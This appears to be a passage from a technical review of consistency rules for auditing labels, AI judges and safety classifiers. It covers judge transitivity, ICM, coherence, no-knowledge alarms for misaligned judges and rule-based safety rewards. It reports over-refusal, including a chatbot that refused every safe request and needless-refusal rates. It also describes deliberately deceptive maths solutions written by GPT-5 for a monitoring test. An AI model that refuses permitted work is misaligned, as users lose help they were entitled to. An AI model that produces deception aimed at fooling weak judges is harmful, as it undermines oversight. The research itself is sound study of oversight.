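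The order rule would expose that judge immediately. When a judge's verdict on a pair changes with the order of the answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, unless the answers are equally good. Gemma-2-9B changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs, so at least 11% of its verdicts were wrong. But it disagreed with people on about 26%. If it was equally accurate in both orders, the remaining 15% or so were cases where it disagreed with people in both orders.

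Liu and colleagues also reworded each judge's instructions ten times. For most judges, wordings that made the verdict depend less on the order of the items being compared also brought it closer to human preferences. Transitivity correlated instead with how often a judge repeated its verdict when asked again.

Asking the judges to reason before answering often made them less transitive. DeepSeek-V2's transitivity score on the summaries fell from 93.1% to 79.4%, while its agreement with people rose from 72.7% to 74.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges may apply different standards to different pairs when they reason.

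*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested more recent judges on long answers to questions that require an explanation, looking for cycles among sets of three answers. Not every set can be tested, because if a judge prefers B to both A and C, any verdict on A and C is consistent.

| Judge | Violations of transitivity | Agrees with people | Change in agreement after swapping the answers |
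|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 points |

Gemini's violation rate was more than three times GPT-4o's, but the two models' rates of agreement with people differed by only about one percentage point. The last column probably understates the effect of order, because verdicts that become correct after the swap cancel out verdicts that become wrong.

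The link is weak partly because many cycles involve answers of nearly equal quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI judges violate transitivity more often on such answers. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these close pairs dominate the usual measures of inconsistency, although they often matter least for recovering the human ranking.

A judge can also score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two judges scored each answer three times. Llama-3-8B was exactly consistent 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Llama's scores correlated less with human ratings than Qwen's did. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

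### Repairing inconsistent comparisons

Liu and colleagues also used transitivity to clean training data. Their method, REPAIR, scores each answer by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by the number of comparisons it was in. It then ranks the answers by score and replaces the original labels with comparisons that follow the ranking.

Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, and an annotator wrongly records D as better than A. A and B then have two wins and one loss each, while C and D have one win and two losses each. REPAIR puts A back above D but leaves A tied with B and C tied with D. If the annotator had instead recorded B as better than A, B would have three wins, and REPAIR would keep the mistake.

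The researchers tested REPAIR on 14,800 human comparisons of summaries, after flipping 10% of the labels at random. The share of sets of five without a cycle fell from 98.4% to 87.6%, so most sets still looked consistent. They then trained Llama-3-8B on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Agrees with people | No cycle among five | Same verdict in both orders | "Better" and "worse" agree |
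|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| With 10% of labels flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with "worse" questions added | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

The repair made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. The repaired set was about twice as large as the original, so the extra comparisons may explain part of the gain in consistency. The results also don't show how many of the flipped labels REPAIR restored, which a developer looking for errors would most want to know.

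Consistency can still be useful in itself, for example when a program uses a judge to sort many answers. Sorting programs skip comparisons whose results should follow from earlier ones by transitivity, so an intransitive judge can cause errors in the ranking. In a sorting test by Liu and colleagues, Phi-3-mini produced slightly better rankings than GPT-3.5 despite agreeing with people slightly less often on single pairs. But Mistral-7B, which was more transitive than either, produced the worst rankings of the five judges tested.

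### Internal Coherence Maximization

Rules can also help a model label data without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The method searches for a set of labels that predict one another and break no consistency rule.

ICM uses a pretrained language model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. To test a label, it shows the model all the other labelled examples and asks how probable this label is. The score for the whole set is

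U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of all labels) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually between 20 and 50. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, usually one that a rule connects to an example already labelled. The search can also return to labelled examples and correct them.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
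4. If this creates a contradiction, try every permitted combination of labels for the two conflicting examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, accept it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and with time.

Step 5 lets the search escape a poor early guess. With the published settings, it accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth.

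Step 4 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. When α is 50, raising the probability of a single label from 50% to 60% adds about 9 points to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2, one for each direction in which the formula counts it. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

They tested ICM on three tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), identifying true answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers (Alpaca). The rules were simple. Two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources:

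| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels and did 2.5 points better than the human labels on Alpaca. Those human labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four, so the result doesn't show that ICM would beat carefully collected human labels.

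In another task, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of their answers on the test examples were right. A model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, the same as one trained on correct labels.

### How much do the rules contribute?

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, results on TruthfulQA got only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. Those labels predict one another perfectly but contain no information. The order rule prevents this, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true.

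The rules therefore mainly stop the search from collapsing, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to how well the labels predict one another. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that uses only logical consistency to look for knowledge inside a model, reached only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca.

Consistency rules alone cannot identify the correct labels, as the paper shows with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The rules require exactly one true statement in each pair, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. One of the four gets both comparisons right, and another gets both wrong. Choosing between them requires the model's existing understanding of "harmless".

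ICM fails when the model has no such understanding. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which the preferred one always mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model this. ICM's accuracy was no better than chance. A safety policy with an unusual definition of harm could cause the same problem, since the model would tend to find labels that fit the ordinary meaning.

A model may also find a pattern unrelated to the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods with the same purpose as ICM on data that contained other prominent patterns. All the methods did worse on such data, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they used idealised datasets.

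Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet. This version divides the data into parts and relabels each part with a model trained on the others, much as confident learning does. When labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match, so a confident mistake can overwrite correct labels.

With 5,000 comparisons, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. But an assistant trained with the ICM reward model matched the human-supervised one overall, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored both assistants, so these results are not direct evidence of human approval.

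A developer could look for mistakes in human labels by comparing them with ICM's labels and reviewing the disagreements, though nobody did this in these experiments. When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the models trained on them did worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes probably follow from what the model misunderstands, and a similar model might not detect them.

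### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model assigns to the whole set, predicting each answer from the ones before it. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others.

Coherence also measures how briefly the labels can be described. If the model gives a set of labels a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, an efficient code based on the model needs 100 bits to record them. Choosing labels with a short description is a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions so that a learner doesn't just memorise its training data.

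Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a labelling's accuracy on N randomly chosen examples with known labels and its accuracy on all examples. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√((2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

For a labelling of 100 bits, 10,000 known labels and δ = 5%, the bound is about 10 percentage points. For 1,000 bits, it is about 32 points. The bound holds for all labellings at once, so it still applies if a developer picks the labelling that fits the known labels best. But it requires known labels, and the claim that coherence alone can replace them is only a conjecture in the paper.

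Qiu and colleagues also prove that the best model for measuring coherence is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers, where "best" means maximising a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases. In practice, this favours a pretrained model. They caution that this doesn't make coherence better in practice than other forms of regularisation, which they haven't compared it with.

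The most coherent labels aren't always the most accurate, even if the model's probabilities are right. In one example, people choose one sauce for a burger and one for fries. There is a 30% chance that someone picks mayonnaise for both, and a 17.5% chance for each of four other combinations, none of which includes mayonnaise. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent guess, but it is right only 30% of the time for each food. Guessing mustard for the burger and ketchup for the fries would be right 35% of the time for each.

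One experiment suggests that coherence can help a weak judge. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when told to, convincing but incorrect ones. When a very small model assessed the solutions individually, it assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. A score based on how well solutions to related problems predicted one another was higher for the honest ones. Qiu and colleagues note that this score might not detect deception that arises naturally or through training.

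### Alarms that need no correct answers

A developer can also check judges against each other. Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 answers is unsafe, and they disagree on 30. As with the two annotators in the earlier example, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, the rate of disagreement, so at least one judge is no more than 85% accurate.

This argument only rules out combinations of judge accuracies that contradict the observed votes. It doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent. It also doesn't estimate how reliable each judge is, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does to combine several judges' comparisons.

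*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this idea into an alarm for yes-or-no judgements. The alarm uses only the total number of times each judge gave each label and a requirement such as "every judge must be right more than half the time on both labels".

Suppose judge 1 marks 60 of 100 answers unsafe and judge 2 marks 20. If 60 answers are truly unsafe, judge 2 has found at most a third of them and fails the requirement. But if 30 are truly unsafe, both judges could pass, so the alarm is not triggered. If judge 1 instead marks 80 answers unsafe, judge 2 can pass only if fewer than 40 are truly unsafe, and judge 1 only if more than 60 are. Both can't be true, so at least one judge must have failed.

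*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the alarm to any number of labels. The unknowns are the correct total for each label and counts such as "true ties that judge 1 called a win for A". These counts must add up to the judge's observed totals and to the correct totals. The accuracy requirement adds further inequalities. All these conditions are linear, so a standard method called linear programming can check whether any solution exists. If none does, the alarm goes off. According to *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, the check takes less than a second.

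Corrada-Emmanuel tested the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a dataset for evaluating AI judges. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the panel of researchers who had created MT-Bench. Each grader chose answer A, answer B or a tie:

| Grader | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%, but the totals in the table don't support this. Suppose the correct labels were 6 wins for A, 15 for B and 4 ties. The researchers could then have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both graders would have been right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label, so the alarm should go off only if the required accuracy is above 67%.

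GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties among the 25 comparisons, far below 50%, when measured against the majority judgment of human experts. The totals alone can't prove this, because they are also compatible with much better performance.

Looking at individual comparisons gives more information. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) counts 9 disagreements among the 25 comparisons. At least one grader was therefore wrong on 5 or more, so that grader's overall accuracy is at most 80%.

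The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and it assumes that every comparison has a correct answer. Its most serious limit is that it "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect", as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges.

A developer could treat a set of human labels as one more source, as in weak supervision. If two AI judges pass the check together but fail it when the human labels are added, either the human labels or the AI judges are less accurate than required.

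## Where would trustworthy rules come from, and can a constitution supply them?

Every check described so far depends on rules that someone trusts, such as "self-harm instructions are self-harm content" or "every judge must be right more than half the time". If a rule is wrong, the check flags correct labels. A developer could take rules from label definitions, a written policy, or patterns in existing data. What a violation proves depends on the rule's source.

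### Definitions, policies and regularities

Some rules follow from what the labels mean. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system that uses labels such as "fully complies", for a complete and accurate response, and "partially complies", for a response to at least some part of the request. Any response that fits the first label also fits the second, so a record with only the first contains a mistake, regardless of anyone's views about safety.

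Other rules are developers' decisions. In the example policy of Mu and colleagues, a refusal to give criminal advice should include a short apology and avoid judgemental language, but another developer might want a sterner tone. If an annotator gives top marks to a refusal that scolds the user, the label breaks the policy, but that doesn't show that the policy is right.

Many relations hold only most of the time. Refusals are usually short, for example, but a long refusal isn't a labelling error. As with softened rules, an exception is only a reason to recheck the label.

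### How written principles enter training

A constitution here is a list of written principles for a model's behaviour. Bai and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A language model applies the principles to produce training data, including comparisons between answers, and developers combine this with human data to train the chatbot and its reward model. Mu and colleagues object that the principles are too general. For example, "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI to decide what counts as harmful.

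A principle that ranks two answers is of little use for checking labels. A developer could test the rankings for cycles, but no combination of labels on a single answer would violate the principle. A constitution can supply rules for checking labels only where it is specific enough that two readers would agree on whether an answer complies.

Mu and colleagues start from a more detailed policy, which sorts requests into categories and gives each category one of three response types. The model should comply with safe requests. Requests for criminal advice, for example, should get a "hard refusal", which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. People who express a wish to harm themselves should get a "soft refusal", in which the model acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods.

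The researchers then break the policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology", because they found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. A grading model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. During training, the chatbot's reward is the score from an ordinary reward model plus a weighted sum of these probabilities.

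To set the weights, they generate four answers to each request, typically one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. The weights should make each better answer outscore each worse one by at least 1 point. If the ordinary reward model scores an answer with forbidden content at 2 and the ideal refusal at 0.5, the propositions must add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal's score than to the other answer's.

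Unlike Constitutional AI, this method doesn't first turn the rules into comparisons for a reward model. That step can go wrong. A chatbot trained on the researchers' own human data at first refused every safe request in their evaluation. The annotators had included a bad refusal for only a third of the safe requests, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. No consistency rule would have found this problem, because every label could have been correct.

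The researchers added more bad refusals, trained the chatbot again, and compared it with two others in a human evaluation:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, although the chatbot trained on human safety data produced no unsafe content at all.

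### Testing a preference against the policy

The policy treats the same proposition differently depending on the response type. These are some of its requirements:

| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal |
|---|---|---|
| States inability to comply | Required | Desired |
| Partially complies | No requirement | Required |
| Fully complies | Unacceptable | No requirement |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required |
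| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Must be absent | No requirement |
| Provides resources, such as links | No requirement | Preferably absent |
| Judgemental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Few of the 21 propositions imply or exclude one another by definition. "Fully complies" implies "partially complies", and a refusal that provides resources also adds content beyond a brief refusal. But "states inability to comply" doesn't exclude "partially complies", because an ideal soft refusal declines to give a method while still responding to the person's distress. "Contains an empathetic apology" doesn't strictly imply "contains a short apology" either, because an empathetic apology can be long.

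Most of the usable rules are therefore policy rules, which apply only once someone has decided what type of response the request needs. Suppose a request calls for a hard refusal. Answer A apologises and declines, while answer B does the same and adds some links. An annotator who prefers B has broken the policy, because it calls for only a brief refusal.

In one of the experiments, some annotators similarly favoured answers to self-harm conversations that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. Soft refusals without such resources rank higher under the policy, so a check would flag these preferences if the rejected answer was otherwise as good. But for a user in the United States, the number might be the most useful part of the answer, so a flagged preference would depart from the policy without necessarily being a misjudgment of what would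 help.

Mu and colleagues used the propositions to train and evaluate chatbots, not to audit human labels. An audit would have to allow for the grading model's mistakes. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, their best grader was right 93.6% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 90.9% for the apology, 98.3% for the statement of inability, and 88.8% for additional content. If those errors are independent, the grader would judge all three correctly for 79% of answers, and would do so for both answers in 63% of comparisons. Not every mistake would change which answer ranks higher, but many labels could be flagged because of the grader's errors. The researchers also tuned the grader's instructions on answers from this set, so it may do worse on new ones.

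The choice of grader matters a lot. The next-largest model was right about additional content only 10% of the time and about statements of inability only 29% of the time, so a check that relied on it would be worse than guessing.

### Rules that help a filter can be wrong for labels

R²-Guard, the safety filter with rules such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm", uses 52 rules in total. In the published version of the paper, Kang and Li (2025) divide them into 35 direct rules, which link a category to "unsafe", and 17 indirect rules, which link categories to each other. Four of their examples would have very different value as checks on labels:

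| Rule | What a violation would prove |
|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions imply self-harm | A mistake, by definition |
| Self-harm implies unsafe | A departure from a policy that says so |
| Weapon use implies violence | Little, since target shooting is an exception |
| Self-harm intent excludes self-harm instructions | Little, since one text can contain both |

The filter can handle exceptions because it treats the rules as evidence. Separate classifiers first estimate the probability of each category and of "unsafe". The filter then lowers the probability of each combination of labels for every rule the combination breaks, much as Ding and colleagues do with softened rules.

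Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" a probability of 45% and "unsafe" 48%. If the two are independent, there is a 23% chance that the text is about self-harm but not unsafe. The rule "self-harm implies unsafe", with the average weight that Kang and Li learned for their rules, makes this combination about 260 times less probable. After rescaling, the probability of "unsafe" is 63%, so two scores below 50% can together be enough to flag a text.

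Kang and Li tested the filter on six safety datasets. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Rules used | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (highest category score) | 0.833 |
| Direct rules | 0.841 |
| Indirect rules | 0.436 |
| Both | 0.882 |

Indirect rules alone do badly because they don't connect any category to "unsafe". Direct rules alone barely help, and they lowered the score slightly on three of the six datasets. Using both improved the score by 0.138 on a dataset that Kang and Li built themselves, and by an average of 0.031 on the other five.

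These results show that relations among categories help a filter recognise unsafe text, but not how many wrong labels the rules could find, because the experiments treated the datasets' labels as correct. A developer could list the texts that people marked as safe but the filter rates as almost certainly unsafe, though a person would still have to read them.

### How detailed should the rules be?

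When every category implies "unsafe", many low category probabilities can add up. If 35 categories each have an independent probability of 5%, strict rules would raise the probability of "unsafe" from 5% to 24%. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by acting only on the strongest single rule.

Their system turns a written policy into logic. A language model estimates the probability of facts such as "the request is harmful" and "the answer gives harmful instructions", and a program called ProbLog combines them. If these facts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, ProbLog gives the rule for unsafe compliance a probability of 0.72. This is above the 0.5 cut-off, so the system instructs the chatbot to refuse or rewrite its answer.

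Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of the policy with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand. They tested the versions on 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, and another AI model judged the results. When they increased the number of facts from 4 to 16, harmful answers fell from 2.0% to 0.5% of unsafe requests, and needless refusals fell from 16.4% to 14.4% of safe ones. Increasing it to 24 changed neither figure. That is only three fewer harmful answers and five fewer needless refusals, so it is weak evidence that detailed rules work better.

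An ordinary AI judge allowed more harmful answers than the 16-fact version (12 against 1) but caused fewer needless refusals (13 against 36). The logical version would appeal to an auditor mainly because it records the probability of every fact and rule. If it flags a correct label, a person can see whether the model misread the answer or the policy contains a bad rule.

### When principles conflict

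Sometimes every possible label breaks a policy. Suppose a user who expresses a wish to die also asks for help with a crime. Under the policy of Mu and colleagues, a hard refusal must not add anything to a brief refusal, while a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, so no answer can satisfy both rules. Whichever answer an annotator prefers will break one of them, unless the policy gives one response type priority. In PL-Guard, for example, the rules against harmful help override the rules against needless refusals.

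Relabelling removes a violation caused by a wrong label, because the correct label satisfies the rules. But if the violation comes from a conflict between principles, relabelling only changes which rule the record breaks, and the developer has to change the policy. Balcan and colleagues assume that the correct labels always form a legal labelling. Conflicts between principles break this assumption, so a violation no longer proves that a label is wrong.

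In practice, people settle these conflicts without recording that they did. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms have to decide how to apply principles that conflict or are underspecified, which gives them considerable discretion over how to rank answers.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and collected responses from twelve leading models. They found principles that contradicted each other and principles too vague to separate better responses from worse ones. Responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

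That ratio doesn't measure how often principles conflict. The scenarios were also designed to force trade-offs, so principles probably conflict less often in ordinary conversations than in these scenarios. But disagreement could still help a developer sort violations. If many annotators or models split over the same kind of request, it makes sense to check the policy first. If one annotator disagrees with everyone else, it makes more sense to recheck that annotator's label.

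### Rules learned from a classifier's mistakes

Rules can also come from data. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to give each image a broad label and a specific one, such as "tank" and "T-14". They gave their rule-learning program no information about which specific labels belonged under which broad ones.

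For each label, the program uses training images with known correct labels to select a set of signs that the classifier is wrong. One sign that "tank" is wrong might be that the classifier's specific label is a type of artillery. Other signs come from a second, less accurate model and from classifiers that each recognise a single class.

The program looks for the set of signs with the highest F-score. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 100 images as tanks, and one set of signs flags 120 tank labels, 80 of them wrong, for an F-score of 73%. Adding a sign that flags 30 more labels, half of them wrong, raises the F-score to 76%, which favors keeping it. The signs that connect specific labels to broad ones are exclusion rules, and Kricheli and colleagues report that the program recovered most of the true exclusion rules.

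They compared the learned rules with a neural network trained to predict the classifier's errors. The last two columns of the table show how many of the classifier's specific labels were wrong and how many images had a broad label that contradicted the specific one. The wrong-label counts follow from the reported accuracies.

| Dataset | F-score, neural network | F-score, learned rules | Wrong specific labels | Contradictory labels |
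|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2% | 83.2% | 740 of 1,621 | 126 |
| ImageNet50 | 69.0% | 77.8% | 299 of 2,100 | 25 |
| OpenImage36 | 63.7% | 65.8% | 5,079 of 12,002 | 362 |

The learned rules did better on every dataset, but exclusion between broad and specific labels can explain only a small part of their success. Someone who knew the true hierarchy perfectly could have found at most 17% of the faulty images in the first dataset, 8% in the second and 7% in the third by looking for contradictions. The program must have found most of the errors through the other signs, such as disagreement with the second model.

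The researchers also tested the method with noisy training labels. They removed specific classes from the training data and relabeled the affected images with the remaining classes. As they removed more classes, the program gradually became worse at detecting errors and recovering the exclusion rules. This tested only one kind of noise, and the task was still to find a classifier's errors, not errors in the labels themselves.

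### Adjudicator's answer key

Rules could also come from an existing classification scheme. *Adjudicator*, the system in which several AI agents correct labels with a knowledge graph, used the category tree of an online shop. The test set had 1,000 product titles, half of them with a category known to be wrong. The full system's F-score was 0.99, compared with 0.59 for the same agents without the graph and 0.48 for a single language model.

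The 0.99 doesn't show that the system can find unknown errors. The system relies mainly on the distance in the tree between the recorded category and the correct one, so it needs the correct category as an input. The agent that sees this distance has instructions to report an error whenever it is above zero, and that agent's vote decides the result. In effect, the system checks each label against the correct one, which explains the near-perfect detection rate and the absence of false alarms.

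The version without the graph is a fairer test because its agents didn't see the correct category. It found 45% of the errors, and 85% of its flags were right. However, half the labels in the test were wrong, compared with about 15% in the full dataset. If 15% of the labels were wrong and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same, only about half of its flags would be right.

The tree alone also can't reveal a contradiction, because each product has only one recorded category.

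### Learning rules from the labels under suspicion

Kricheli and colleagues treated their training labels as correct, apart from the noise they added themselves. A developer who doubts their own labels would be learning rules from the same data the rules are supposed to check.

Learning rules from the labels themselves can work if the mistakes are rare and scattered. Suppose annotators forget to mark "self-harm content" on 5% of the answers they have marked as "self-harm instructions". A program that accepts any rule with fewer than 10% exceptions would learn that self-harm instructions imply self-harm content, and it would flag the 5%. If a misunderstanding made the annotators omit "self-harm content" 40% of the time, the program would reject the rule and flag none of the omissions.

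Rare concepts are a problem even if the labels are correct. If a dataset contains only 20 answers with self-harm instructions and none of them breaks a proposed rule, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 14%.

Artificial data can be circular too. To learn the weights of their rules without human labels, Kang and Li generated random category scores and labelled an example unsafe whenever any score was above 0.5. This labelling assumes that every category implies "unsafe", so the learned weights can't reveal an error in the rules that link categories directly to "unsafe".

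If all annotators shared a mistake, the program would learn it as a rule. In the earlier example of a team that marks every mention of suicide as unsafe, the program would learn that any mention of suicide implies "unsafe". Like confident learning and Docta, it would then flag the one correct label as an error.

However, people can read and reject a learned rule, unlike a classifier's internal values, as NELL's researchers did with some of its inference rules. Someone who knows the safety policy would probably notice that the rule about suicide is wrong. They could then recheck all the labels that follow the rule instead of the one that breaks it.

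## Which errors can no set of rules see?

Wrong labels can satisfy every rule even when all the rules are correct. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, have studied an extreme form of this problem. In many of their systems, a network identifies concepts in an input, such as a red light in a photo, and fixed rules turn the concepts into an output, such as "stop". Labelling every concept is expensive, so people often label only the outputs.

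### Red lights and pedestrians

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) describes a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should. More training data wouldn't correct the swap, because the network already makes the right decision about stopping for every photo.

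A solution like this is a reasoning shortcut. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) calls such shortcuts "invisible at the label level", meaning that correct outputs don't reveal them. The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. For example, an ambulance that uses this network and may cross red lights in an emergency would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

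Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the combination the network predicts, and β the rules that turn a combination into an output. The network has taken a shortcut if α(g) differs from g for some combination, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination in the training data.

Two yes-or-no concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", have four combinations. Only "no red light and no pedestrian" means go, so the network must identify that one correctly. It can map each of the three "stop" combinations to any of the three, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, each group of M combinations with the same output multiplies the number of possible mappings by M to the power M.

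### Symmetric rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A set of rules is symmetric if exchanging some of the concepts breaks none of the rules.

The earlier dataset with four harm categories is fully symmetric. Its only rule is that each answer belongs to exactly one of violence, self-harm, fraud and harassment, and this rule does not distinguish any category from the others. The four names can be assigned to the four kinds of answer in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. All 24 satisfy the rule, but only one is correct.

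More specific rules leave fewer possibilities. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, a network must match four images to the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. The digits for the first and last images must add up to 3, and so must the digits for the middle two. Eight of the 24 possible mappings satisfy both rules.

A simple test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and see whether a rule breaks. If none does, there is a shortcut. But a shortcut can still exist when every such swap breaks a rule. Suppose three images stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the image before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 all at once does not.

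Subsumption rules are less symmetric than exclusion rules. In the example with four labels on one answer, if the heads for "unsafe" and "self-harm content" swapped meanings, an unsafe answer about fraud would count as self-harm content but not as unsafe. This breaks the rule that self-harm content is unsafe. No exchange of the four labels satisfies all three rules.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

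An "if–then" rule holds whenever its "if" part is false, so a network can satisfy the rule without learning the concept the rule was meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested for this constraint-satisfaction shortcut with handwritten digits. They gave the network labels for every digit except 6, plus the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network could satisfy this rule by learning to recognise sixes, but also by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9.

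They compared their own method with several earlier ways of training a network with rules, including the semantic loss:

| Method | Upside-down sixes not called 9 | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 100% | 0% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

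With the semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule perfectly but never recognised a six. A reward head for self-harm instructions could fail in the same way by always outputting "no". The tightness measure of Balcan and colleagues is meant to detect this kind of failure.

### How the problem carries over to oversight data

If two classifier heads, one for violence and one for self-harm, take the same answers as input and are trained with an exclusion rule but no human labels, they can swap categories and still produce only records that the rule allows. Their errors are not independent, so the theorems that link rule violations to errors don't apply.

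Experiments confirm that networks can learn the wrong concepts in this situation. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits that were labelled only with their sum. With three common methods, the networks identified 8–13% of the digits correctly, about the same as random guessing.

Reward heads normally have human labels for each concept, and heads that swapped violence and self-harm everywhere would contradict nearly all of them. But human labels don't rule out a consistent confusion about one kind of answer. For example, every annotator might mark answers about dangerous online challenges as violence, although the policy counts them as self-harm. The heads would learn this mistake along with the correct categories for other answers. Their predictions would match the labels, and every record would have exactly one category,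 so neither check would reveal the mistake.

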